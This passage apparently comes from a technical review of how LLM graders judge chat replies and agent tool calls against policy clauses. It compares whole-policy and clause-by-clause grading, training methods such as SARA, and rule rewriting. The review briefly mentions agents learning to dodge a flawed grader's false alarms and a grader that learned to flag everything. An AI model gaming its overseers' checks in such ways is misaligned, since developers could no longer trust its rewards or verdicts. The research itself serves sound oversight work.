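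An auditor uses a grader to find violations, but an agent trained with the same grader tries to avoid being flagged, so it might learn to avoid whatever sets off false alarms, including things the policy allows. The experiment shows that errors on a single clause can change what a model learns about tool-use conversations, even when programs check most of the other clauses.

### Do differences between graders reach the trained model?

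Liao and colleagues warn developers to measure this kind of inconsistency before using a grader as a reward model. They didn't train a chat model or an agent on the shifted verdicts, so they can't say how much harm the shift would do. They also classify deliberative alignment as a method that combines separate verdicts on individual rules, but OpenAI's announcement describes a reward model with access to the policies and doesn't mention separate verdicts. Neighbouring clauses may therefore already be present when that model assigns rewards.

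The closest test on trained models varied the grader rather than the clauses it was given. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and scientific questions with rewards from five different graders. The choice of grader alone produced a substantial spread in the trained models' scores. The models produced text responses rather than tool calls, and different graders vary in more ways than one grader does under two sets of clauses. Still, the result makes it plausible that a large shift in one grader's verdicts would also affect the model it trains.

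Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that averaging the graders' scores didn't beat the best single grader. They got better results by giving more weight to confident graders and leaving out responses on which the graders strongly disagreed. A developer could similarly judge each attempt under two retrieved sets of clauses and leave it out of training if the verdicts differ. But the verdict should change when only one of the sets contains an exception that applies, and dropping every such attempt would remove the examples from which the agent could learn that exception.

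## Does judging one clause at a time solve the problem?

Asking about one clause per call stops neighbouring clauses from affecting the verdict, but it doesn't always improve the verdict. In tests on chat responses, weaker graders often improved a great deal when they judged this way. Stronger graders gained less, and one did worse on rules that don't depend on each other. The method also fails whenever the call leaves out an exception that the clause needs.

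### The whole policy or one rule at a time

*SafePyramid* tested two ways of grading its chat conversations. In one, the grader reads the full policy and lists the violated rules. In the other, it gets a single rule, along with preselected relevant context from the policy, and answers whether the chatbot violated that rule. Software then collects the answers into a list.

The scores in the table give partial credit for nearly correct lists of violated rules. When a conversation violates six rules, half of the score requires an exact list, and the other half allows up to one missing rule and one wrongly added rule. Each cell shows the score with the full policy, then the score with one rule at a time.

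| Grader | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% → 64.5% | 56.8% → 69.9% | 32.9% → 32.1% | 54.2% → 55.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 56.8% → 65.3% | 12.1% → 64.7% | 2.1% → 27.2% | 23.6% → 52.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 55.7% → 58.3% | 8.8% → 53.4% | 0.9% → 21.9% | 22.5% → 44.5% |

The two specialised policy models gained most where rules depend on each other. With the context selected for it, the 120B model beat GPT-5.5 with the full policy (64.7% against 56.8%). It could evidently apply an exception when shown it alongside the rule, but it couldn't find the right exception among 29 rules and keep track of what that exception changed.

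GPT-5.5's average score rose only slightly, and even that gain is doubtful because the two averages don't cover quite the same conversations. The scores exclude cases the model declined to judge, which were 7.9% with the full policy but only 2.1% with single rules. The average also hides a 13-point gain on rules with exceptions and a 6-point loss on independent rules.

The loss is the more surprising of the two, because an independent rule needs no context. GPT-5.5's share of exactly correct lists fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. If errors are independent across the 16 rules, the error rate per rule rose only from about 3.8% to 4.5%.

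The full list may have helped GPT-5.5 tell similar rules apart. In the smart-home conversation from the earlier section, one rule forbids the chatbot from explaining how to share recordings without further consent, and another only requires a warning whenever it discusses sharing. The chatbot broke the first and followed the second. A grader that sees only the second rule might penalise the advice anyway, while one that sees both can attribute the violation to the first rule. This is a guess, because *SafePyramid* breaks down errors by rule type only for the full-policy runs.

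Judging one rule at a time doesn't help a grader that can't apply a rule. DynaGuard-8B averaged 6.5% on the single-rule test, the only test it was given because it can't return a list of rules.

### Why this amounts to near-perfect retrieval

The single-rule test gives the grader roughly $D(r)$, defined in an earlier section as the target rule and every rule it depends on, and almost nothing else. In the published sample policy, each exception or condition includes the number of the rule it changes, so assembling the context takes little more than a lookup.

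A retrieval system usually has no such numbers to follow. The invented exception about retention settings, for example, doesn't mention the confirmation clause. If retrieval misses the exception, the grader can't compensate by reading more carefully.

The policies with exceptions and conditions contain about 12.6 such rules each. If retrieval found each of them 90% of the time, independently, it would find all of them for only

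$$0.9^{12.6}\approx 27\%$$

of policies. Missing an exception that doesn't apply does no harm, so the damage would be smaller than this figure suggests. Still, GPT-5.5's 69.9% is best read as what separate judging can achieve when retrieval makes no mistakes. A grader with the full policy may misread an exception, but it always has the exception in front of it.

### Are isolated verdicts more accurate?

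*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for separate calls. It tested graders on whether chat responses met the requirements in their instructions. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to requirements the response met and requirements it missed, was 82.2% when it judged each requirement in its own call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%.

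Pan and colleagues built the benchmark in a way that favours separate calls. They first had four models judge whole checklists and threw away every requirement on which the four agreed, which left only requirements that are hard to judge in a checklist. The same models then judged these requirements individually, and two further models settled the cases still in dispute. If judging requirements individually causes errors of its own, the reference labels contain some of them. Two people who checked 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

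The gap also depended heavily on the kind of instruction. In multi-turn conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 83.5% with separate calls and 57.9% with the checklist. For requirements from a system prompt, the closest of the four types to a developer's specification, it scored 81.5% and 79.7% respectively. Qwen's two scores on these requirements were less than half a point apart. The headline gap of 7 to 12 points therefore probably overstates what a developer would gain by splitting up a specification.

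*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared isolated and joint verdicts on medical conversations with those of GPT-4.1:

| Grader | Isolated verdicts matching GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts matching GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The two smallest models matched the reference more often when they judged the criteria together. This is awkward for a study whose training method treats isolated verdicts as the standard, but it's weak evidence that joint judging is more accurate. The study doesn't specify whether GPT-4.1 judged the criteria singly or together when it produced the reference verdicts. If it judged them together, some of the same interference could have affected its verdicts, making the models' joint verdicts look more accurate than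 they are. The differences are also small, since 4.4 points is at most 22 verdicts across 50 test conversations with up to ten criteria each.

Human labels would be a better reference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used them for 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven public benchmarks. The texts include chat replies, essays and chemistry answers, but no tool calls. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged every pair twice, once with one criterion at a time and once with the whole rubric. The paper's main purpose was to compare these graders with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

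The decision models' verdicts stayed the same throughout, so they provide a fixed baseline for comparing the two ways of judging. The language models were significantly more accurate than one decision model, Jev, in four of 27 comparisons when they judged one criterion at a time, and in three when they read the whole rubric. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the counts were five and six. These counts are coarse and could miss shifts of a point or two, but they give no sign that separate calls made the graders much better.

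Separate calls also did little to reduce one group of errors. Rao and Callison-Burch identified 84 cases in which Jev was most confident and wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts when judging criteria separately and 96.8% when judging them together, about twice the rate that independent errors would produce. The human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria don't state. If so, a grader will misread those criteria whether it judges them separately or together.

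For tool calls, judging one clause at a time seems to help a grader detect violations, as in ShieldAgent's rule-by-rule test. But it doesn't stop the grader from reporting violations that didn't occur, as the false alarms in *PROBE* show.

### Halo effects

Rao and Callison-Burch treat criterion-by-criterion judging as their main setting because of the halo effect, which psychologists first documented in human raters about a century ago. A rater who likes someone overall tends to score that person's separate qualities too similarly. A grader could make the same error with clauses. If it judges the log-deleting agent generally helpful, it may be too lenient about the missing confirmation, much as Claude Haiku 5.5 cleared the melatonin advice after seeing no major violations.

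Judging each clause in a separate call stops the verdict on one clause from influencing the verdict on the next. But the grader still reads the whole trajectory every time, so its overall impression can still affect each verdict. For example, a polite closing message could make the grader more lenient on the confirmation clause even when that clause is the only one in the prompt.

Halo effects also complicate the use of human labels. In HelpSteer2, one of the seven benchmarks, people scored chat replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.94. Helpful replies tend to be correct, but a correlation that high suggests the raters were partly scoring the same thing twice. A grader with a similar halo effect could match such labels better than a grader that judged correctness on its own.

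### Keeping a single call

Keeping all the clauses in one prompt and requiring a verdict on each takes fewer grader calls than judging them separately. Liao and colleagues found mixed results when they tried this on chat responses. Compared with asking a simple question about the whole ruleset, it made Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna significantly more consistent with the verdicts they gave when judging each clause separately, but it made Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5 significantly less consistent.

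A developer therefore has to test the prompt on the particular grader. The test should also include correct answers, because less agreement with the separate verdicts isn't necessarily worse.

Asking for reasons helped more clearly in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. When the grader had to give reasons before each verdict, its accuracy on whole checklists rose by 9.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.0 points for GPT-4.1. Neither model reasons at length unless asked. Most of the graders that Liao and colleagues used reason at length by default, which may be why a stricter output format helped them less.

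For models that already reason, more effort seems to help mainly where clauses interact. In *SafePyramid*, almost all of GPT-5.5's gains at its highest reasoning setting were on policies with exceptions, conditions or invented terms. High effort brought no visible gain on the largely independent criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch used. At that setting, the language models significantly beat Jev in two of 27 comparisons, down from four at the default setting.

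Both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 show the same pattern in agentic harnesses such as Claude Code. GPT-5.4's share of exactly correct lists on policies with exceptions rose from 32.8% to 36.8% in OpenAI's Codex and to 38.7% in Claude Code. On independent rules, its share fell from 60.5% to 60.0% in Codex and to 59.3% in Claude Code.

These gains of 4 to 8 points are smaller than the 16 points GPT-5.5 gained on exact lists when it judged such policies one rule at a time. But in the harness, the model had to work out which exceptions belonged to which rules, so the harness result is the more realistic guide for a developer who has no record of those connections.

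### What separate calls cost

Each separate call has to include the trajectory again. Let $T$ be the length of the trajectory and instructions in tokens, $c$ the length of a clause, $g$ the number of tokens the grader writes per clause, $w$ the price of an output token relative to an input token, and $n$ the number of clauses. Measured in input tokens, the costs are

$$\text{one call}=T+nc+wng,\qquad \text{separate calls}=nT+nc+wng$$

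The only difference is the $n-1$ extra copies of the trajectory. Many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it matches the start of an earlier prompt, so putting the trajectory before the clause can make those copies much cheaper. The table uses invented but plausible values: a trajectory of 6,000 tokens, clauses of 30 tokens each, 200 tokens of reasoning per clause, output at five times the input price, and repeated text at a tenth of the normal price.

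| Clauses | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, repeated text discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the log example) | 11,150 | 35,150 | 13,550 |
| 57 (the simplified Model Spec) | 64,710 | 400,710 | 98,310 |

With the discount, separate calls cost about 20% more for five clauses and 50% more for 57. Without it, they cost three times as much for five clauses and six times as much for 57.

In practice the gap for a long list can be wider, because graders write less about each rule when there are many. At Gemma's average of 28 tokens per rule, the single call would come to about 15,700 tokens, and the separate calls would come to six times as much even with the discount. But most of the single call's saving comes from shorter reasoning about each rule.

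Rao and Callison-Burch paid modestly more to judge short texts one criterion at a time. Their submissions had between four and five criteria on average, and separate judging cost 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric judging for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's ratio would have been about 1.55 at list prices, because the service that routed the requests added a larger markup to the whole-rubric run. The extra copies of the text matter more for agents' trajectories, which can be far longer.

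Jev was much cheaper than either option. It judged all 5,003 pairs for $0.063, reading all of a submission's criteria in one request, while Gemini with separate calls cost 325 times as much. But nobody has tested whether criteria in the same Jev request affect each other.

### When to give a clause its own call

The log example needs two calls, not five. The exception, the shared-folder condition and the clause on needless questions all affect how to read the confirmation clause, so these four belong in one prompt with their ranking. The file-size clause can go in another. At the discounted price, the two calls would cost about 11,750, only 5% more than putting all five clauses in one call.

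Separating clauses this way makes most sense for a prohibition the developer means to be absolute, such as "No other objectives", because a long ruleset can make graders more lenient about it. It also makes sense for small or specialised graders, which gained most in *SafePyramid*, and when a developer needs to know exactly which clause the agent broke.

Judging one clause at a time is a poor choice when nobody has worked out which clauses modify which. The grader then never receives the exceptions and misjudges every case that depends on one, whereas a grader that reads the whole policy will make only some mistakes with them. For a strong grader and a short list of independent clauses, the extra calls may bring no benefit. They also make it more likely that a random false alarm will fail a compliant agent, unless a single call covering all the clauses is just as error-prone on each one.

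For a long specification, a developer could have several graders read the whole list and send only the clauses they disagree on to separate calls. Pan and colleagues used this procedure to label their data. When their four models all agreed, their shared verdict matched human labels 96.6% of the time on a set of 506 cases. On the disputed cases, a majority vote matched only 69.5% of the time. But graders can agree because they are all lenient in the same way, so the absolute prohibitions should get their own calls even when the graders are unanimous.

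## Can graders be trained, or rules rewritten, to reduce interference?

Separate calls keep neighbouring clauses out of the prompt. Other methods try to make a single joint call more reliable by training the grader, rewriting the rules or changing how the model processes them. Training has made joint verdicts much more consistent with isolated ones, and rewriting has helped less. There is little evidence on whether the verdicts also became more accurate, and nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on a grader of agents' tool calls.

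### Training a grader on its own isolated analysis

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes a training method called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the word probabilities of another, the teacher. In SARA, both start as the same model, but the student gets the whole checklist while the teacher gets one rule at a time. The student therefore learns to write about each rule as if the others were absent.

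Each training step works as follows:

1. The student judges a chat response against all the rules, writing an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. Software separates the analyses from the rest of the answer, which consists of the verdicts, headings and formatting.
3. For each analysis, the teacher gets the same words with only the matching rule in its prompt, and computes how likely it would have been to write each one.
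4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's, so the target changes slowly.

Step 4 uses two losses, which are quantities that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t\in A_i}D\big(p_t^{R},\,q_t^{\,r_i}\big)\qquad\quad\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}D\big(p_t^{R},\,q_t^{R}\big)$$

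Here $p_t^{R}$ is the student's probability distribution for the token at position $t$ when it reads the full ruleset $R$. The teacher's distribution is $q_t^{\,r_i}$ when it reads only rule $r_i$ and $q_t^{R}$ when it reads all the rules. $A_i$ contains the positions in the analysis of rule $i$, $A$ contains the positions in all the analyses, and $S$ contains all other positions. $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the two losses use slightly different versions of it.

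The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$, pulls each analysis towards what the teacher would write in isolation. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$, keeps the rest of the answer close to what the teacher would write with all the rules. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}+0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}$. Without the second loss, within tens of steps the model could no longer produce the required format.

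SARA changes the analysis and relies on the verdict to follow from it. Because the verdicts belong to $S$, SARA never trains them directly to match the isolated verdicts.

The training software also shuffles the rules at every step and sometimes adds rules from unrelated conversations, so that the student doesn't learn to rely on a fixed order or treat every rule as relevant.

### How much more consistent the graders became

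The table shows how often a grader's joint verdicts all matched its isolated verdicts on the same response, before and after training.

| Grader | ResearchQA | HealthBench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 59% | 22% → 34% | 41% → 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 52% | 34% → 38% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% → 42% | 36% → 36% | 41% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% → 34% | 8% → 18% | 24% → 41% |

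The rise from 22 to 59 on ResearchQA is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions. The number of neighbouring rules also stopped mattering for Qwen3-8B. Before training, its joint scores differed from its isolated ones by an average of 0.147 points with two rules and 0.260 with eight. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.08 in both cases. When the test added unrelated rules, the trained Qwen3-8B kept all its verdicts on 62.0% of questions, up from 25.5% before training.

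Training did not improve Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where its agreement per rule slipped from 88.7% to 88.1%. According to the study, this grader was already fairly consistent, and yes-or-no verdicts give training a coarser signal than scores do. That explanation is incomplete, because Qwen3-14B judged the same yes-or-no criteria and improved from 87.4% to 90.3%. With only 50 test conversations, chance may have hidden a small gain.

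The training carried over to other kinds of checklist. Qwen3-14B, trained only on ResearchQA, kept 82.0% of its isolated verdicts on FLASK, compared with 72.2% before training and 80.3% when trained on FLASK itself. On HealthBench, agreement rose from 87.4% to 89.0%, but the share of conversations with no changed verdict stayed at 34%. A developer might not have to retrain the grader for every new specification, although all three datasets consist of fairly independent criteria.

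A simpler method did just as well as SARA on consistency. Qwen3-14B's isolated answers were pasted together into joint answers, and the model was fine-tuned to reproduce them. On ResearchQA, this gave 54% exact match, against 52% for SARA. But SARA changed the original grader less, preserving 92.5% of its isolated verdicts, compared with 89.2% for the simpler method.

Both figures are below 100%, so the isolated verdicts also changed during training. Some of the improvement in consistency could come from isolated verdicts moving towards joint ones, which is the opposite of what SARA is meant to do.

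### Why matching isolated analysis can be wrong

SARA gives its teacher only the target rule, without the clauses that rule depends on. Suppose the user in the log case had switched on automatic deletion. A teacher given only the confirmation clause will favour an analysis that ends in a violation. If the student is also given the exception and applies it correctly, its analysis will differ from the teacher's, and training will push it to stop mentioning the exception. For a specification, the teacher would need the full set $D(r)$, meaning the clause and everything it depends on. The rubric-interference study didn't try this.

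SARA can also carry mistakes from isolated grading into joint grading. Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench matched GPT-4.1's more often than its isolated verdicts did. SARA pulls the joint analysis towards the isolated one, so it should lower the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1, which did fall from 77.3% to 73.1%. The study nonetheless concludes that SARA preserved quality in all its models.

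Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this account. Its joint verdicts also started out ahead, but training raised their agreement with GPT-4.1 from 72.6% to 75.5%. One possible reason is that SARA makes graders write more. Llama's joint answers grew from 273 to 465 tokens on HealthBench, and more thorough analysis might have corrected some errors. But Qwen3-8B's answers also grew, from 405 to 611 tokens, without the same benefit. Both changes in agreement are small for a test of this size.

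SARA is harder to apply in practice because it requires matching each rule to the words that belong to it. The required format made this easy in the main experiments, but many current graders reason freely before they answer, and may discuss several rules in one paragraph or return to an earlier rule. For Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, the study assigned each rule the first paragraph that mentioned it, and exact match on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%.

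### Rewarding the verdict implied by separate calls

Liao and colleagues trained Gemma-4-31B with a reward for its overall verdict on the whole ruleset, so they didn't need to divide up its reasoning. They first asked the untrained model about every rule in a separate call, twice per rule, for about 4,100 chat exchanges. From these answers they calculated how likely each overall verdict was to be the right combination of separate verdicts. With $P_i$ for the share of the two answers on rule $i$, the rewards are

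$$r(\text{yes})=1-\prod_i P_i(\text{not yes}),\qquad r(\text{no})=\prod_i P_i(\text{no})$$

and "unsure" gets the remainder. If the separate calls never found a violation and were never unsure, "no" earns 1 and "yes" earns 0. During GRPO training, the model judged each exchange eight times against the full ruleset, and training favoured the better-rewarded verdicts.

Two smaller rewards encouraged the grader to list every verdict and to give an overall verdict that agreed with the list. A grader could also become consistent by changing its verdicts on single rules, so a penalty kept those verdicts close to the original model's.

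After training, the grader's inconsistency rate on 500 new exchanges fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained grader changed 36.4% of its ruleset verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so nearly all the changes were to ruleset verdicts, as intended. It still returned all three possible answers, and its reasoning about the full ruleset grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens. An earlier attempt to fine-tune models on examples of consistent reasoning had generalised poorly to new exchanges.

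More than a third of exchanges remained inconsistent, and without ground truth nobody can tell how many of the revised verdicts were corrections. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training could equally well have moved the single-rule verdicts towards the ruleset verdicts, and they argue that developers should choose the direction deliberately.

The choice matters because random false alarms add up across separate calls. If the untrained grader wrongly flags each of the 57 rules more than about 1.2% of the time, "yes" earns more than half of the reward on average for a response that breaks no rule, so training favours flagging it.

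Something like this may have happened to the smaller Qwen3-8B. The same training substantially reduced its inconsistency, but afterwards it answered "yes" to almost every question about the full ruleset, and 81.6% of its ruleset verdicts had changed. A grader can score well on this measure by flagging everything if its separate calls nearly always find something to flag. Such a grader would be useless as a reward for training an agent, because it would fail every attempt.

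Basing the reward on the median of several answers per rule would reduce the random false alarms, though not the recurring ones.

### Rewriting the ruleset

RuleForge, also from Liao and colleagues, leaves the grader alone and searches for clearer rules. It has two sides, both played by Gemma-4-31B. A scenario generator writes chat exchanges that are hard to judge under the current rules, and a rule amender revises the rules so that those exchanges become easier. The aim is the ruleset $C^{\star}$ whose hardest scenario is least ambiguous:

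$$C^{\star}=\arg\min_{C}\Big[\max_{s}\,\text{Amb}_C(s)+\lambda\,\Omega(C)\Big]$$

$\text{Amb}_C(s)$ is the ambiguity of scenario $s$. To measure it, RuleForge has Gemma judge the scenario under twelve strategies for interpreting rules, then computes the entropy of the verdicts. The entropy is 0 when all twelve verdicts agree and grows as they spread out. $\Omega(C)$ penalizes departures from the original rules' intent, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

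In each round, the amender drafts several revised rulesets and keeps the best one. When the grader becomes consistent enough on the current scenarios, the generator adds harder ones. The amender and generator each receive a record of their own earlier attempts and scores. In practice, a revision's score uses the average ambiguity over the current scenarios instead of the worst case used in the formula.

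Liao and colleagues ran the search ten times and tested the two highest-scoring rulesets on 500 new exchanges. With these rewrites, 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges changed from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% changed from consistent to inconsistent. Gemma was inconsistent on roughly 72% of exchanges with the original rules, so it would still be inconsistent on more than half with the rewrites.

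Rewriting rules yields a smaller gain than training, but a developer can do it for a closed model whose weights they cannot access. People can also read the rewritten rules and object to them. RuleForge's search rewards agreement between interpretive strategies and does not measure the gap between joint and isolated verdicts, so the reduction in that gap is a by-product of clearer rules.

Both rewrites added priority rules. In one, the user's explicit instructions come first in a conflict, followed by the safety and legal rules, then the rule about adapting length and structure. In the other, the safety and legal rules come before everything else. Both rewrites also added exemptions to individual rules, such as allowing a less warm tone when the user asks for one.

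The researchers suggest that stated priorities may help because they replace the ranking a grader would otherwise apply silently. The separate calls also include these priority rules, which is the closest this work comes to judging a clause together with its exceptions. The isolated verdicts may therefore have become more lenient too, which would also narrow the gap between them and the verdicts reached when clauses are graded together.

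### Two clear rulesets with different meanings

Rewriting a rule can remove ambiguity by changing what the rule allows. The two rewritten rulesets can lead to different verdicts on the melatonin exchange, in which a parent asked for a plain answer with no talk of doctors and asked what the chatbot would do with its own child. Under the first ruleset, those explicit instructions outrank the rule against regulated advice, so the chatbot's personal recommendation is arguably allowed. The second requires the chatbot to refuse any request for personalised medical advice, so the same response is a violation.

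RuleForge gave both rulesets a penalty of zero for departing from the original intent. Liao and colleagues also judged both to be valid readings of the simplified, unranked list, which omitted OpenAI's authority levels. But in the Model Spec itself, users cannot override root-level rules, and a ruleset that puts the user's instructions above the safety rules reverses that order.

The penalty was unlikely to catch this. A language model assigns it by following a scoring guide, and the guide's examples of revisions that deserve no penalty include priority rules that set up a "reasonable hierarchy". The researchers say that people should check every ruleset RuleForge produces and that its designers should choose the hierarchy.

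In the log specification, such a search might find that the exception leaves unclear whose confirmation it waives. An amender could fix this by still requiring the owner's confirmation or by waiving every confirmation. Either change would bring the twelve interpretations into agreement, but under the second, the colleague who owns the folder would lose the right to be asked.

Neither rewrite changed the two rules most relevant to agents' actions, "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" and "Control and communicate side effects". The search used only a user's prompt and a chatbot's reply, which rarely reveal what is unclear about those rules. A version of the search for agents would need to generate trajectories with tool calls and their results.

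### Training on hard distractors

The remaining methods change the text the model reads or how it learns to use that text. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models to answer questions despite misleading passages, using 800 questions with five passages each. In half the examples, one passage contained the answer and the other four were the most distracting available. In the rest, all five were distractors. For comparison, they trained the same models on passages from ordinary search, with and without a reranker.

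Training on hard distractors raised overall accuracy by up to about 7.5 percentage points over ordinary training. The table breaks down the gains for the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell gives accuracy after training on reranked search results, then after training on hard distractors.

| Question set | Answer in one of the passages | Answer in none of them |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 63.2% → 59.8% | 19.9% → 32.0% |
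| PopQA | 75.1% → 71.2% | 18.0% → 21.6% |
| TriviaQA | 87.5% → 87.0% | 58.4% → 68.9% |
| WebQA | 59.6% → 59.7% | 30.4% → 36.8% |

The model improved mainly when none of the passages contained the answer, which means it got better at ignoring them and answering from memory. That would be a problem in a grader, because the developer wants it to report that no clause applies when retrieval misses the governing clause. A grader that relied on memory would instead apply its own idea of good conduct.

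When the answer was present, the equivalent of having the governing clause in the prompt, the larger model did slightly worse or about the same. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, gained a few points on three of the four question sets.

A version for graders would need different training data. Training could pair the confirmation clause with near misses, such as the clause on security incidents, and reward the correct verdict. The data would also need cases in which the retention setting is on; otherwise the grader might learn to ignore every clause that looks like an exception. When the governing clause is missing, the correct answer should be "no applicable clause".

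### Keeping a clause with its exceptions

A developer can keep exceptions with their rules by recording how clauses are connected before splitting the specification. Whenever the retriever finds a clause, it can then use these records to add every clause that modifies that one or is modified by it, along with any ranking between them.

In the log example, plain retrieval with $k=3$ missed the confirmation clause. With the connections stored, $k=1$ would be enough to find it. The top-ranked clause, on shared folders, leads to the confirmation clause, which leads to the exception and the clause on needless questions. The file-size clause is not connected to any of these and would not be retrieved.

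No published test seems to isolate the effect of storing clauses this way. The single-rule test in *SafePyramid* comes closest, but its policies already number the connections.

For most specifications, someone has to find the connections between clauses. A language model could propose connections for people to check. It would make sense to keep the doubtful ones, because a missing connection can hide an exception from the grader completely, while an unnecessary one adds a distractor that the grader may ignore.

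Following every connection could also retrieve most of the document, because general rules, such as a tie-break rule, apply to all clauses. These rules are better placed in every prompt as fixed text, so that the stored connections link only clauses that specifically modify each other.

### Encoding policies separately

Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWatch*, changed how a model reads safety policies when it judges whether a video breaks any of them. A language model normally processes a list from top to bottom, so its internal representation of the fifth policy can depend on the first four. In SafeWatch, each policy attends only to its own words, the question and the video, and all the policies get equivalent positions. The order of the list should therefore not affect how the model encodes each policy.

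SafeWatch encodes the policies separately, but it writes a single response containing a description of the video, a verdict on every policy and an explanation. While writing it, the model can draw on all the policies and on what it has already written. If interference comes from one analysis influencing the next, as the attention measurements behind SARA suggest, separate encoding doesn't prevent it.

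The published results don't establish how much SafeWatch's mechanism helps. SafeWatch averaged about 72% accuracy on its benchmark, compared with 29% to 34% for the model it was built from, but it had been trained on the benchmark's training data. When Chen and colleagues shuffled and reworded the policies, SafeWatch's accuracy was 64.7%. GPT-4o, which has no such mechanism, scored 43.1%, close to its usual 43% to 45%. If the two tests cover similar videos, SafeWatch lost more accuracy than GPT-4o. The rewording could explain this, since training may have tied SafeWatch to the original phrasing.

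Encoding every clause of a specification separately would cut off an exception from its rule while the model works out what each one means. A developer could combine grouping related clauses with separate encoding by storing the confirmation clause with its exception and condition, then encoding that group as one unit, apart from the clause on file sizes. This requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't possible with a closed grader.

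### Scoring the grader's reasons

A grader can reach the right verdict by applying the wrong clause, and a reward based only on verdicts would reinforce that. *AdaGuard* adds a score for the reasoning. Its small grader reads a user's message with a list of policies and returns a verdict on each policy in one answer. During training, GPT-OSS-120B rates the reasoning on each policy from 1 to 5, and the rating $Q$ multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by

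$$m(Q)=1+\frac{Q-3}{4}$$

A rating of 5 gives a factor of 1.5 and a rating of 1 gives 0.5. If the verdict is wrong, poor reasoning increases the penalty by up to half, but good reasoning doesn't reduce it.

The training software also compares the verdict with one the grader gives without reasoning. The base reward is 1.5 when reasoning corrects an error and −1.25 when it spoils a correct verdict. A corrected verdict earns 2.25 with excellent reasoning and 0.75 with the worst. Under a scheme like this, if the log-deletion grader returned "violation" because it misread the security-incident clause as a ban on deleting logs, it could earn a third of what it would have earned by applying the confirmation clause. Highly rated reasoning brings no bonus when it was unnecessary, so the grader can't gain extra reward by explaining easy verdicts.

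The reasoning-quality rating had a modest effect on accuracy. The four versions tested in *AdaGuard* had F1 scores within two points of each other. The two without the comparison against no-reasoning verdicts scored about 80 but reasoned about every policy. With the comparison alone, the grader reasoned about 25% of policies and scored 78.1. Adding the quality rating raised the score to 80.0, with reasoning on 37% of policies. With the rating, the grader could therefore skip reasoning on most policies and still match the accuracy of the versions that always reasoned. The experiment didn't test whether the rating stopped the grader from mixing up policies, which would require changing the neighbouring policies and checking whether the verdicts flipped.

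The model that gives the rating can also make mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B seemed to mix up two rules in the laser-pointer exchange, so it could miss the same mistake in the reasoning it rates.

### Choosing a training target for tool calls

Isolated verdicts could be a poor training target for graders of agents. Mishra and colleagues tested a flight-booking grader that read one policy at a time, and it still raised many false alarms. A joint grader trained to match its verdicts would learn to repeat those errors.

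When a clause depends on plain facts, scripted cases with known verdicts are a better training target. Developers could show the grader each scripted trajectory with different neighbouring clauses and reward it for giving the correct verdict every time. The grader would lose reward if the clause on file sizes changed its verdict, but it would still have to give a different verdict when the retention setting is on.

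The test should use clauses and tools that never appeared in training. Otherwise a grader could learn that deleting without asking is usually the violation in these scripts and score well without reading the clauses.
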